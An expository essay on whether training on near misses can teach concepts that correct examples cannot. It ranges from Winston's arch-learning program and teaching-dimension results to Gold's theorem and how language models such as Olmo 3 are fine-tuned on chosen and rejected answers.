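# Can training on near misses teach models concepts that correct examples cannot?

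## What a near miss is, and what the question means

A near miss is an example or answer that is wrong for one small, specific reason. Here is a correct solution to a school equation, with a near miss beside it.

| Correct solution | Near miss |
|---|---|
| 3(x − 2) = 12 | 3(x − 2) = 12 |
| 3x − 6 = 12 | 3x − 2 = 12 |
| 3x = 18 | 3x = 14 |
| x = 6 | x = 14/3 |

In the right-hand column, the 3 multiplies the x but not the 2. Every later line follows from the one above it, so three lines differ from the correct solution but there is only one mistake. A student can see how to solve the equation from the left column alone, but one who studies both columns, and knows which is correct, also sees a critical step and a tempting shortcut that gets it wrong. The question is whether this extra information can teach something that correct solutions, however many, would not. Researchers first asked this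 about programs that learned simple concepts, then about schoolchildren. It now matters in practice to developers of language models, who train them on large collections of better and worse answers.

The term goes back to the computer scientist Patrick Winston, whose 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, introduced a well-known program that learned what an arch of toy blocks is. McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2010), in *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses*, give Winston's definition of a near miss as a negative example, labelled as such, that differs from the concept in a single respect. The label matters as much as the closeness, because without it a student might well take the right-hand column above for another way of solving equations and copy it. A correct example is an instance of the concept, or a right answer, shown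 with no wrong one beside it.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, call an answer a near miss if it is plausible but incorrect. This is looser than Winston's standard, because nobody counts the differences between the wrong answer and the right one. Still, most wrong answers are not near misses. The paper pairs the question "Which substance is a compound?", whose correct answer is table salt, with three kinds of wrong answer. "Salt water" comes from the question's own list of options, "reduce the energy requirements" from a different science question, and "is playing the piano" from an unrelated test. Anyone can rule out "is playing the piano" without knowing chemistry, because the words do not fit the question. Ruling out "salt water" requires distinguishing a compound from a mixture, which is what the question is about.

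Near misses can also be made deliberately. *SeaPO* (2025) gives a language model a question, an existing answer and a description of one type of error, and instructs it to rewrite the answer to include that error. An evaluating model then checks whether the error is there. This is closer to Winston's idea, but the instruction does not tell the model to leave the rest of the answer unchanged, so the rewrite may differ in other ways and needs to be checked for them.

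(The phrase has other uses. In *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) a near miss is a question that a model gets wrong when it answers freely but right when it sees the same question as multiple choice. There the term describes how close the model was to knowing, and an answer could qualify without looking at all like the right one.)

### How a language model learns from answers

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions, so they train it further on answers, usually in several stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe such a sequence in *Olmo 3*, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their sequence is convenient to follow because they published the data and code along with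 the models.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a model to imitate given answers. Each item is a question with one answer, and training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make that answer a more probable response to the question. The smaller of the two Olmo 3 reasoning models, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 2.3 million such items. Other language models wrote most of the answers, and the team filtered some of them for correctness, for example by running Python programs against tests. SFT is therefore the stage that uses correct examples, or at least answers that the developers consider good. If an answer contains an error, the model learns to imitate the error too, because nothing in an ordinary SFT item marks an answer as one to avoid.

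Next comes preference fine-tuning, in which each item is a question with two answers. The one marked as better is called the chosen answer, and the other is called the rejected answer. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In the older method, developers first train a separate "reward model" to score answers as people would, then train the language model to earn high scores. Ettinger and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and works directly on the pairs (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026).

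"Chosen" and "rejected" only rank two answers against each other, so both can be wrong, and the rejected one can still be good for another purpose. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) concerns answers that solve the task but miss a requirement in the prompt, such as a required format or language. Its method uses each pair twice, once with the original prompt and once with the labels swapped and a different prompt that the originally rejected answer satisfies.

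No one has to compare the two answers, either. For the preference stage of Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took 200,000 prompts and had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model write every chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family write every rejected one. They assumed that the larger model does better overall. They filtered only the chosen answers, reasoning that an incorrect rejected answer might provide a useful contrast.

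The last stage is reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program scores them. For mathematics, the Olmo 3 checker compares the model's result with a reference answer, using algebra software so that two ways of writing the same number count as equal, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs the model's program on a set of tests. Training makes answers that score above their group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. If every answer in a group gets the same score, none is above or below the average, and Ettinger and colleagues dropped such groups from training.

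Reinforcement learning also sets right answers against wrong ones, and some of the wrong ones will be near misses that the model produced itself. But the mathematics checker scores only the result, so it would give the near miss in the table the same 0 as a page of nonsense. A model can still learn which step was at fault from many attempts that go wrong in different places, but no single score contains that information. Open-ended conversation has no reference answer to match, so the team had another language model grade the replies between 0 and 1. Those grades are judgments that can be wrong, so the word "checker" does not really suit that model.

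### Three meanings of "cannot"

The claim that near misses teach what correct examples cannot has at least three readings, and its defenders do not always mean the same one.

On the strictest reading of the question, even an unlimited number of correct examples leaves the concept undetermined. Suppose a teacher has in mind a set of whole numbers, which is either all of them or all of them up to some limit. The teacher names members of the set one at a time and eventually names every member. If the numbers so far are all below 1,000, the learner may guess that there is a limit. But the teacher can hold back larger numbers until the learner guesses a limit, then name a number above it, and repeat this forever. A learner who never guesses a limit avoids this trick, but will always be wrong if there is one. No strategy succeeds in every case. A single near miss would settle the question, because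 a learner who is told that 1,000 belongs and 1,001 does not knows that the limit is 1,000.

The general theory comes from Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied it to the detection of hallucinations, fluent statements that are false. They proved that a detector which sees only correct statements must fail for most collections of possible truths, while one that also sees false statements, labelled as false, can succeed for every countable collection. (Not every collection is hard. Karbasi and colleagues offer the multiples of an unknown number as a hopeless case, but this looks like a slip: the smallest multiple is the number itself, it must turn up sooner or later, and from then on the smallest number seen gives the right answer.)

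The evidence for this reading is mathematical proof, so more data or faster computers will not get around it. But it has two limits as evidence about near misses. First, the learner in Karbasi and colleagues' proof eventually sees every item in the domain with its label, so the theorem shows the value of wrong examples in general, not of close ones in particular. Second, the learner in these proofs has to succeed for every concept in the collection, even when the examples come in the least helpful order. A child, or a language model trained on much of the internet, starts out treating some concepts as more likely than others, and may find the right one where the theory doesn't guarantee it.

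A weaker reading is that correct examples do determine the concept, but too many of them are needed. This claim about efficiency can be tested by training on each sort of example and comparing the learning curves. In *Lecture 15* of an MIT course, Winston (2010) presented the arch as a case of one-shot learning, where a single well-chosen example changes what the learner believes. With a modern model, Hamdan and Yuret found that training on 6,615 correct answers to science questions raised accuracy from 60 to 66 percent. When they added a second component trained on wrong answers, increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 alone raised accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points. The difference is large, but it was measured on multiple-choice tests, with models already trained on a great deal of science text. Learning curves can show that a particular learner needed fewer examples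 of one sort, but not that it could never have learned the concept from the other.

Correct examples also cannot teach a concept when none are available. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that good training data may be too expensive to collect, as with a doctoral-level survey of scientific literature, or may lie beyond present human expertise, as with a unified theory of physics. The question is then whether wrong answers can teach some of what correct ones would have taught. Direct evidence is hard to get, because a trained model is hard to grade when nobody has the right answers. Researchers therefore pick tasks with known answers, keep the good answers out of the training data, and use them only to measure the result. How far their findings carry over to tasks with no known answers is a separate question, and probably the hardest one in this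 area.

A result that answers the question under one reading does little to answer it under the others. Gold's theory gives no reason to expect that a few hundred wrong answers will beat several thousand right ones, and Hamdan and Yuret's curves don't show what to do when there is no answer key.

### Right against wrong, and wrong against less wrong

The table at the start compares a right answer with a wrong one, but a learner can also compare two wrong answers. For example, the near miss that ends in x = 14/3 could be paired with a solution that makes the same mistake with the bracket and then also subtracts 2 from 12 instead of adding it, giving 3x = 10. Both solutions are wrong, but the near miss is better, so a preference pair with it as chosen and the other as rejected would be legitimate training data.

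A model can learn about the addition from such a pair, but not about the bracket, because both solutions get the bracket wrong in the same way. Pairing a right answer with a wrong one avoids this gap in principle, since the right answer has none of the wrong one's errors, but someone must have the right answer. With two flawed answers, someone only needs to know which is better. Geng and colleagues, who call this delta learning, argue that the difference in quality between two weak answers can improve a model that would get worse by imitating either.

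This matters most for frontier tasks, at which the model being trained rarely or never succeeds and for which few or no correct answers are available. Each of the three stages has trouble with these tasks. SFT has little or nothing to imitate. Reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success, because a group of attempts that all score 0 gives no direction for improvement. If a checker exists, as it does for many problems in mathematics and programming, it can identify even one lucky success, which gives the model a correct example to learn from. Without a checker, a success could go unnoticed. Only preference fine-tuning can start from failures alone, and it does so by comparing wrong answers with less wrong ones.

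Tasks without a checker are not unusual. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of current models by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and some of these tests require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A developer who wanted to train a model to do better would have failed designs but no program to score them. The failures could still form preference pairs if someone could tell which of two designs was closer to being useful. METR's researchers presumably could, but it would take up their time. Having a model make the comparison would save that time but be riskier, because models did worse than people at scoring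 philosophical arguments in another METR test.

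## How Winston's program learned from a near miss

Winston wrote his thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, under Marvin Minsky and published the work in 1975 as a chapter of *The Psychology of Computer Vision*. The program is tiny by current standards, but it stores everything it has learned as a short list of relations that a person can read, so we can see exactly what each near miss changed. This is much harder with a language model, whose knowledge is spread over billions of numbers.

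The program works on scenes described as networks, in which the nodes are objects and the links are relations between them. Researchers at Edinburgh later rebuilt the program, and the manual for that version, *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (Bundy, 1981), describes a typical arch in thirteen statements. Three give the shapes of blocks a, b and c. Three more state that the posts, a and b, are standing and the top, c, is lying. One states that a is to the left of b, and two that a and b each support c. The last four state that each post touches the top and that the top touches each post. The list doesn't mark which statements are important, so a being to the left of b might be as essential to an arch as a supporting c.

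### The arch, scene by scene

Porter (1983), in *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning*, describes Winston's procedure as a loop. The program takes the first arch as its initial description of the concept. For each later scene, which the teacher labels, it matches the objects in the scene to those in the description, lists the differences, and revises the description to account for them. The loop ends when the teacher is satisfied. Four scenes are enough to show all the main steps.

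| Scene | Label | Difference from the description so far | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standing bricks with a third lying across them | Arch | No description yet | The scene becomes the description |
| The same bricks, with the third on the ground | Not an arch | The posts do not support the third brick | The posts must support the top |
| The third brick back on top, but the posts pushed together | Not an arch | The posts touch | The posts must not touch |
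| The posts apart again, with a wedge on top | Arch | The top is a wedge | The top may be a brick or a wedge |

In the second scene, the bricks are the same and the posts are in the same place, but the top is on the ground, and the teacher labels the scene a negative example. The scene would still be an arch if support were optional, so the program changes the mark on the support relations to MUST-BE. In the third scene, the posts touch, which is a relation the description lacks. The teacher labels this scene negative too, so the program adds the relation with the mark MUST-NOT. In the 2010 lecture, Winston called these two moves "require link" and "forbid link". Both specialize the description, so fewer scenes qualify as arches.

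The fourth scene is an arch with a wedge on top, so the program has to generalize instead. It replaces "brick" with a category that includes both shapes, which it finds by going up a tree of categories it was given in advance ("climb tree", in Winston's terms). The program goes up only as far as it must, so the wedge would not lead it to accept a ball on top, provided that the tree has a category for flat-sided blocks. When an arch lacks something in the description that no near miss has shown to be essential, the program can also delete that condition ("drop link").

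Only the two near misses produced a "must". Every arch has a supported top, but the program marks support as required only after it processes a scene that lacks support and is not an arch.

### Why the near miss may differ in only one way

Suppose the teacher had combined the second and third scenes, with the top on the ground and the posts pushed together. The label would still be correct, but the reason could be that an arch needs a supported top, a gap between the posts, or both. The program would have no way to determine which. If it required only the support, it would later accept a top resting on two posts that touch. If it turned every difference into a condition, it would be right, but only because both differences happen to matter. If the teacher had also switched to a red brick for the top, the same approach would have led it to conclude that the top of an arch must not be red.

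This is why the two items should differ only in the respect to be learned, a condition called isolated difference. If they differ in only one way, that difference must be the reason for the negative label. The argument depends on the number of differences, not their size, so a scene that differs from an arch in one obvious way is a better lesson than a scene that differs in two subtle ways.

Correct examples do not need to meet this condition. If the wedge-topped arch had also had taller posts in a different colour, the label "arch" would have shown that none of the three changes mattered. Porter notes that a correct example can differ from the description in any number of ways, as long as the program can still match up the parts. When an example with several differences is labelled negative, the label shows only that at least one of them matters.

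Correct examples can therefore turn a useless wrong example into a useful one. Bundy, Silver and Plummer (1985), in *An Analytical Comparison of Some Rule-Learning Programs*, use the term "far miss" for a wrong example with several candidate differences, and they illustrate it with a program that learns when to put "a" before a word. Suppose its only correct example so far is "chased a ball". It then produces "the dog a chases the ball", which the teacher marks as wrong. Two differences could explain the error. The word after "a" is now an action ("chases") rather than a thing that takes part in one ("ball"), and the tense is now present rather than past. The program might well conclude that "a" belongs only in the past tense. But if it had first seen "a dog chases", which is correct and in the present tense, it would already have ruled out tense, and the same wrong sentence would have left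 only the right explanation.

A program can still learn when some of its examples are far misses. Bundy and colleagues list five responses to them. The program can pick one difference and backtrack if that choice proves wrong, or it can make a separate rule for each difference and use later examples to eliminate the wrong ones. It can also have the teacher identify the difference that matters, or skip the example. Finally, the teacher can arrange the examples so that far misses never arise, which was Winston's solution. The first two responses require extra search and extra examples, while the other three either require effort from the teacher or waste the example.

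Closeness also helps at an earlier step. Before the program can list differences, it must decide which object in the scene corresponds to which object in the description. Bundy's version tries every pairing and keeps the one with the least conflict, assuming that even a wrong example is almost right. Three blocks allow only six pairings, but the number grows very quickly with more objects. A bigger worry is that if the scene is nothing like an arch, the best pairing may be meaningless, and so may the differences the program derives from it. According to Porter, Winston set aside the problem of competing matches and relied on the teacher to keep the differences small.

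### What the teacher has to know

The teacher must label every example correctly, because the program treats each label as certain. The teacher must also order the examples so that, when each wrong one arrives, only one difference could explain why it is wrong. This requires keeping track of the program's description as it changes. Porter defines a near miss by its distance from the current description, which may differ from the true concept. A failed arch with a red top is therefore a near miss for a program that has already seen arches in several colours, but a far miss for one that has not.

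Even to count the differences, a teacher has to know something about how the program represents a scene. Taking the top off the arch looks like one change, and the table above treats it as one, but it alters six of the thirteen statements in Bundy's list, two about support and four about touching. A careful teacher could preserve the statements about touching by laying the third brick on the ground between the posts so that it still touched both. The two support relations would still be lost, and they count as a single difference only because they are of the same kind. McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015), in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, list the need for a teacher who knows the internal representation among the important limitations of Winston's system. They add that Winston tested it only on scenes of toy blocks.

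Barnwell (2018) defends the teacher's role in *Using Near Misses to Teach Concepts to a Human Intelligence System*, a master's thesis that Winston supervised. Barnwell argues that people also learn from a few carefully chosen examples, and that a program meant to resemble them should do the same. Barnwell's program learned a definition of revenge from four examples. In the first, Mary harms Sue, which leads Sue to harm Mary. Two more correct examples changed the person who retaliated and then the person who started it, after which the program accepted anyone in either role. But it also accepted a case in which Sue harmed Mary by accident. After the teacher labelled that case as wrong, the program also rejected accidental harm between two other people.

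The program needed only one near miss here, and the lesson carried over to new names. But it needed so few examples partly because of what the teacher knew. The teacher asked about accidents only because they already knew that accidental harm is not revenge and could guess that the program had missed this.

### Two descriptions instead of one

Winston's program keeps a single description, which doesn't show whether a relation without a "must" is irrelevant or untested. *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task* (Young, Plotkin and Linz, 1977) proposed keeping two descriptions. The lower one covers only what the correct examples have shown to belong to the concept, and the upper one covers everything that no wrong example has excluded. The concept lies between them, and learning is complete when they match.

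Bundy's manual shows how this works for one relation, the contact between a post and the top. Two objects are either separate or touching, and the program distinguishes two kinds of touching, "marries" and "abuts". In the first arch the post and the top marry, so the lower description starts at "marries". The upper one starts at "any relation at all". In the next scene, the post and the top abut. If the teacher labels this scene an arch, the lower description rises to "touching", which includes both kinds. If the teacher labels it a near miss, the upper description drops to "marries". The two descriptions then coincide, and the program has nothing more to learn about this relation.

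Suppose the example was an arch, so that the lower description is now "touching" and the upper one is still "any relation at all". An arch whose post and top were separate would raise the lower description to meet the upper one, which would show that contact is irrelevant. More arches with contact would change neither description. To learn that contact is necessary, the program needs a scene without contact that is not an arch, because only non-arches can lower the upper description. In this system, correct examples can show that a relation is irrelevant but not that it is necessary.

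Correct examples can be enough to reach the right description. Given enough varied arches, the lower description will rise to the true concept and stay there, and a program that used it to classify scenes would make no further mistakes. But correct examples cannot show that the program has reached the concept, since the next arch might always be of a new kind. Bundy and colleagues also observe that learning is guaranteed to be over when the two descriptions meet, and that neither generalizing nor specializing gives this guarantee alone.

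In their reanalysis, Young and colleagues also showed that the order of a given set of examples does not affect the final result, so the teacher has less to get right. Order affects only how much work the program does to reach that result, and if all the correct examples come first, the program never has to undo a decision. Winston had treated the dependence on order as a useful feature of his program.

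But the program can go wrong even when the teacher makes no mistakes. Bundy and colleagues give the example of a simplified grammar rule, under which a noun takes an article ("a" or "the") if it is singular or definite. The teacher first gives the program two correct examples, "a dog chases" and "chased a ball", and then an incorrect one, "a dogs chases". The only difference the program has not ruled out is that "dogs" is plural, so it concludes that a noun with an article must be singular. The teacher then gives it "chased the balls", which is correct even though "balls" is plural, and the program has no description left that fits all four examples.

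The near miss in this example had the right label and differed in only one respect, but the concept contains an "or". An indefinite noun must be singular, while a definite noun can be singular or plural, and the program had no way to limit what it learned to indefinite nouns. An isolated difference therefore shows what went wrong in that one example, but it supports a general rule only if the concept is a list of conditions that must all hold. The concept of an arch is such a list, but that of a good proof or a useful experiment almost certainly is not, because there are many ways to be good and a step that is vital in one proof may have no place in another.

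The program cannot easily diagnose the problem either. A wrong label, a bad guess at an earlier far miss, or a vocabulary without the relevant relation would produce the same contradiction. Each needs a different repair, and Bundy and colleagues warn that the number of combinations to try grows explosively. Bundy admitted that when the 1981 program met contradictory evidence, it would try to remake an earlier choice "and then collapse in a heap".

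### Near misses without a teacher

At Northwestern University, McLure and colleagues built a program in 2010 that finds near misses in its memory. Someone still has to label the examples, but the program pairs them itself. When it is given a new sketch, it retrieves the most similar sketches with the opposite label. If a pair is similar enough, the program aligns the two sketches part by part and treats all the differences as potentially important. Features found only in the correct example become possible requirements, and features found only in the wrong one become possible reasons for rejection.

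Many of these pairs break the rule of isolated difference. In one, the arch had a wedge on top, while the false arch had a flat block on top and touching posts. The program concluded that an arch needs a wedge, the kind of mistake that Winston's restriction to one difference was meant to prevent. It later grouped the wedge-topped arch with a flat-topped one and deleted the requirement, which no longer held for the whole group. Enough correct examples can therefore undo mistakes caused by a far miss, as well as prepare the program for one.

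McLure and colleagues tested the program on 44 sketches: 28 showed one of six concepts (arches, bridges, triangles, squares, and the bones of arms and legs), and 16 were false arches, triangles and squares. The program trained on 33 sketches and classified the other 11, and the team rotated the sets until the program had classified all 44. It got 79 percent right using similarity alone and 86 percent with near-miss comparisons.

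That gain amounts to three sketches. McLure and colleagues tested each score against chance but did not report a test of the difference between them, so the overall improvement could be due to chance. The change in the type of error is more striking. With near misses, the program wrongly accepted two sketches instead of eight, but wrongly rejected four instead of one. Near misses narrowed the concepts, as they should, but in a few cases narrowed them too far because the program had kept a false requirement.

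The 2015 follow-up provides better evidence. McLure and colleagues gave an improved program 60 regions on a map from the strategy game Freeciv, ten each of isthmuses, peninsulas, straits, bays, archipelagos and islands. At its best, the program classified 77 percent correctly. It reached at most 62 percent without near-miss comparisons, and retrieving the most similar stored region scored 53 percent. In a separate test on sketches, both simpler methods scored 55 percent, and near misses brought a 7 percent improvement.

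Each region on the map was a correct example of its own category, and it became a near miss for another category only when the program compared the two, as it might compare a bay with a peninsula. All three methods used the same labelled regions, so the extra accuracy came from the comparisons and not from extra data. The experiment was small, and 77 and 62 percent are each method's best score over a range of settings, so both figures are optimistic. Still, it comes closer than the arch example to isolating what contrast contributes, because the arch's near misses were also additional scenes.

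The team varied how similar two regions had to be before the program would compare them. When the threshold was too low, the program compared regions that had little in common and collected many accidental differences. A threshold that was too high also hurt, and McLure and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" in between. The program uses the same threshold to decide which correct examples to group together, and they attribute the harm at the high end to groups that were too small to expose false requirements. The experiment therefore cannot show how near a near miss should be, because it does not separate the threshold's effect on near misses from its effect on grouping.

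## What correct examples leave undetermined

In Young and colleagues' system, only wrong examples could show that a relation was necessary. If a concept is small enough that we can list every alternative, we can measure how much each example contributes.

### A lamp with five switches

Suppose a lamp has five switches, a to e, and lights whenever a and b are both on. The other three do nothing. A learner has to work out the rule from settings of the five switches, with each setting labelled "lit" or "dark". The learner knows only that the rule is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold, and that each condition requires a particular switch to be on or off. A lit setting is a correct example, and a dark setting that fails only one of the conditions is a near miss.

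Each of the five switches may have to be on, may have to be off, or may not matter, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. Four examples are enough to find the right one.

| Switches that are on | Lamp | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | Lit | 32 |
| a, b | Lit | 4: "a and b", "a", "b", "always lit" |
| b, c, d, e | Dark | 2: "a and b", "a" |
| a, c, d, e | Dark | 1: "a and b" |

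The first example eliminates every rule that requires a switch to be off. Each switch now either has to be on or doesn't matter, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 rules. In the second example the lamp is lit with c, d and e off, so none of those three matters, and four rules remain. The other six lit settings fit all four rules, so more correct examples can't eliminate any of the four.

The third setting lacks only a. The lamp would have been lit under "b" or "always lit", so this setting eliminates both rules. The last setting lacks only b, which eliminates "a". If the third setting had lacked both a and b, it would have eliminated only "always lit" and left three of the four rules.

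The same arithmetic shows why Winston wanted the false arch to differ from the true one in a single respect. After the first example, 32 rules are left. A dark setting that differs from that example in one relevant switch eliminates 16 of them, one that differs in two eliminates 8, and one that differs in all five eliminates only 1. But near misses are not enough on their own either. If the learner had seen the first example and the two near misses, but not the second correct example, eight rules would remain, because nothing would have shown that c, d and e are irrelevant.

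*Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (2025), which also uses a conjunction over five attributes, says that wrong examples are less informative than correct ones. This is true of a wrong example on its own, but comparing it with a correct example that differs in one place shows where the fault is.

### Choosing the most specific rule

So far the learner has had no preference among the rules that fit. A learner that always picks the most specific one does not need the near misses. After the first example it guesses that all five switches must be on, and after the second it guesses "a and b", which is right. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* describes this as the standard algorithm for conjunctions, which starts with every possible condition, even contradictory ones, and deletes those that a correct example violates. The algorithm ignores dark settings, yet it never predicts that a dark setting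 will be lit, because it never deletes a condition in the true rule.

Whether correct examples can teach this concept therefore depends on the learner's bias, its way of choosing among descriptions that fit the examples equally well. A learner with the opposite bias, towards the most general rule, would guess "always lit", and no correct example would ever change its mind. (A language model also has a bias from its earlier training, which may already favour the right concept.)

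A bias towards specific rules is a substantial assumption. *Online Learning of k-CNF Boolean Functions* (2014) interprets it as a prior belief that each condition is more likely than not to be in the rule, which makes the most specific conjunction the most probable one. That belief would be implausible for a lamp with a hundred switches. The learner can still reach the right rule, but only if its correct examples vary enough. If c were on in every lit example, the learner would keep treating c as necessary.

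The correct examples may also fit more than one most specific description. *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains* (Haussler, 1989) studies scenes made of several objects, like Winston's. Suppose one correct example is a red square with a blue circle, and another is a red circle with a blue square. If the learner matches the objects by colour, the scenes have a red object and a blue object in common. If it matches them by shape, they have a square and a circle in common. Neither description is more specific than the other, so a preference for specific descriptions does not help the learner choose. A near miss with a red square and a blue square would eliminate the first description, but so would a correct example with a red square and a red circle.

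Haussler proved that the number of most specific descriptions can grow exponentially with the number of examples, even when every scene has two objects and every attribute is yes-or-no. Deciding whether any description fits all the examples is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### How many examples a teacher needs

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, looked for lessons that work for any learner whose guess fits all the examples, whatever the learner's bias. For each concept in a collection, they counted the fewest labelled examples needed to rule out every other concept in it. The largest of these counts is the collection's teaching dimension.

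For a conjunction with r conditions, the smallest lesson has r + 2 examples if at least one attribute is irrelevant. Two are correct examples that differ in every irrelevant attribute, and the other r are near misses, one for each condition. The lamp's rule has two conditions, so the four examples in the table are the smallest lesson.

No smaller set of examples works. Only a lit setting can show that a switch is irrelevant, and showing c both on and off takes two lit settings. To eliminate the rule "b", the teacher needs a dark setting with b on and a off, since that rule would have lit it. To eliminate the rule "a", the teacher needs a dark setting with a on and b off. No single setting can do both, so each condition needs its own near miss. If all five switches mattered, one correct example and five near misses would be enough. That total, six, is the teaching dimension for conjunctions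 of five attributes.

Goldman and Kearns compare their measure with an earlier one by Balas Natarajan, in which the learner must choose the most specific concept that fits the examples. The two correct examples are then enough to teach any conjunction. For the lamp, this bias in the learner makes the two near misses unnecessary.

Goldman and Kearns also describe a case where one wrong example is enough to teach a concept. There are a hundred items and 101 concepts. One concept includes every item, and each of the others leaves out a different item. To teach "everything except item 17", the teacher only has to label item 17 as wrong. All 99 correct examples would not be enough, because they also fit "everything". But to teach "everything", the teacher has to label all hundred items as correct.

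A learner that knows its teacher is trying to help needs fewer examples. *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (2012) considers conjunctions in which no attribute has to be off. The standard lesson for our lamp would be the setting with only a and b on, followed by two near misses, each with one of those switches turned off. A learner that knows how the teacher chooses examples needs only the first setting. A helpful teacher would have turned off any switch that did not matter, so the learner can infer that a and b are both necessary without seeing the near misses. This inference is unsafe if the examples were not chosen to teach, as is usual with training data collected in bulk.

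None of this explains how near a near miss should be. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that asks for the label of an item it chooses and also receives the closest item with the opposite label. Suppose the concept is all numbers up to some cutoff between 0 and 1. With labels alone, the learner can halve the range at each step, so it needs about ten questions to find the cutoff to within a thousandth. It needs only one question if it also receives the closest contrasting item, because that item is the cutoff.

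Mansouri and colleagues also tried a weaker version, in which the learner sets a maximum distance and may receive any contrasting item within it. For the cutoff problem, the number of questions then grows with the required precision just as it does without contrasts. The closest item was so useful because nothing closer was guaranteed to have the same label as the contrast. The learner can use that guarantee only if it knows how the items are chosen, which Mansouri and colleagues say is often too strong an assumption in practice. They also show that a slight change in how the items are represented can make the closest contrast misleading. Winston's teacher had to know how the program described a scene for the same reason.

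### Gold's theorem and Angluin's condition

The lamp has a finite number of possible rules, and a suitable bias makes correct examples sufficient. When there are infinitely many possible concepts, such a bias may not exist.

Gold's 1967 theorem concerns a learner that receives correct examples one at a time and guesses the concept after each. The examples can come in any order and can repeat, but every member of the concept must eventually appear. The learner identifies the concept "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes, even if the learner cannot detect that it has reached that point.

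Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives the core of the theorem in a simple form. A collection contains an endless chain of concepts, L₁, L₂, L₃, ..., each of which contains everything in the previous one and something more. The collection also has a concept L∞ that contains everything in the chain. No learner can identify every concept in this collection from correct examples.

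To see why, suppose that some learner could. Show it members of L₁ until it guesses L₁, which it must do eventually. Then show it members of L₂. The earlier examples belong to L₂ as well, so for all the learner can tell the concept is L₂, and it must eventually guess that. Continue in the same way along the chain, going back for any items you skipped, so that every member of L∞ appears sooner or later. The full sequence is then a legitimate presentation of L∞. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely many times, so it has not identified L∞, which contradicts the assumption. (The puzzle about whole numbers with or without an upper limit has this structure.)

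Many ordinary collections contain such a chain. According to Gold's abstract, which the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reproduces, correct examples are not enough even for the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize. If every string is labelled to show whether it belongs, a learner can identify any language in a much larger class, the context-sensitive languages. As *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes, a learner given only correct examples can identify every finite set by always guessing exactly the items it has seen so far, but no learner can identify every set in a collection that contains all the finite sets and one infinite set.

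In 1980 Angluin worked out when correct examples do suffice. Each concept must have a "telltale", a finite set of its members with a special property: no other concept in the collection both contains the telltale and lies entirely inside the first concept. Once the telltale has appeared, the learner can guess that concept without the risk that a smaller one is the truth. (The learner also needs a procedure for listing each telltale.)

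The two lit settings in the table are a telltale for "a and b", because any conjunction that accepts both also accepts every other setting with a and b on. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 alone is a telltale. But the set of all whole numbers has no telltale if the collection also includes every set with an upper limit, because any finite sample also fits one of those sets.

A telltale, like a near miss, protects the learner from guessing too broadly, an error that correct examples never contradict. Lange and colleagues report that learners cannot always avoid this error by guessing no more broadly than the examples require. For some collections, every successful learner must sometimes make a guess that is too broad and later abandon it, although no example has contradicted it.

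### When absence is evidence

If the correct examples are a random sample, the learner can also draw conclusions from what never appears. Linguists call this indirect negative evidence.

Suppose someone picks lit settings of the lamp at random. If the rule is "a and b", there are 8 lit settings, so each has a probability of 1/8. If the rule is just "a" or just "b", there are 16, and if the lamp is always lit there are 32. Each new example with a and b on makes "a and b" twice as probable relative to "a", and four times as probable relative to "always lit". Psychologists call this the size principle. Among the concepts that fit a random sample, the smaller ones become more probable as the sample grows. If the learner starts by giving equal weight to the four rules left after the second example in the table, and counts both examples as random draws, "a and b" has a probability of 64 percent.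 After ten such examples, and without the learner having seen a dark setting, the probability is 99.8 percent.

James Horning showed in 1969 that a learner can identify grammars from correct sentences alone if each grammar comes with probabilities for its sentences and the examples follow those probabilities. Language models benefit from something similar when they learn to imitate text, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, so raising the probability of the continuations that appear leaves less for the alternatives.

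The reasoning depends on knowing how the examples were chosen. Suppose the rule is just "a", but the person who picks the settings always leaves b on. The learner will see b on in every example and grow more confident in the wrong rule. A near miss would not correct this, because no setting with a on is dark. The learner needs a correct example with b off.

Karbasi and colleagues note that their impossibility result for detecting hallucinations also holds when the examples are random. This does not contradict Horning, whose learner is given the probabilities that go with each grammar. In the impossibility result, the probabilities can be almost anything. A statement's absence from the examples therefore proves little, because the statement might be true but extremely rare.

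Children seem to learn their first language with little correction. Some researchers argued that indirect negative evidence, which means treating a sentence's absence as evidence that it is ungrammatical, exempts children from Gold's theorem. Johnson replies that it does not, because the theorem applies to every possible learner, including one that uses such evidence. Random sampling helps because it excludes the sequences of examples on which that learner would fail.

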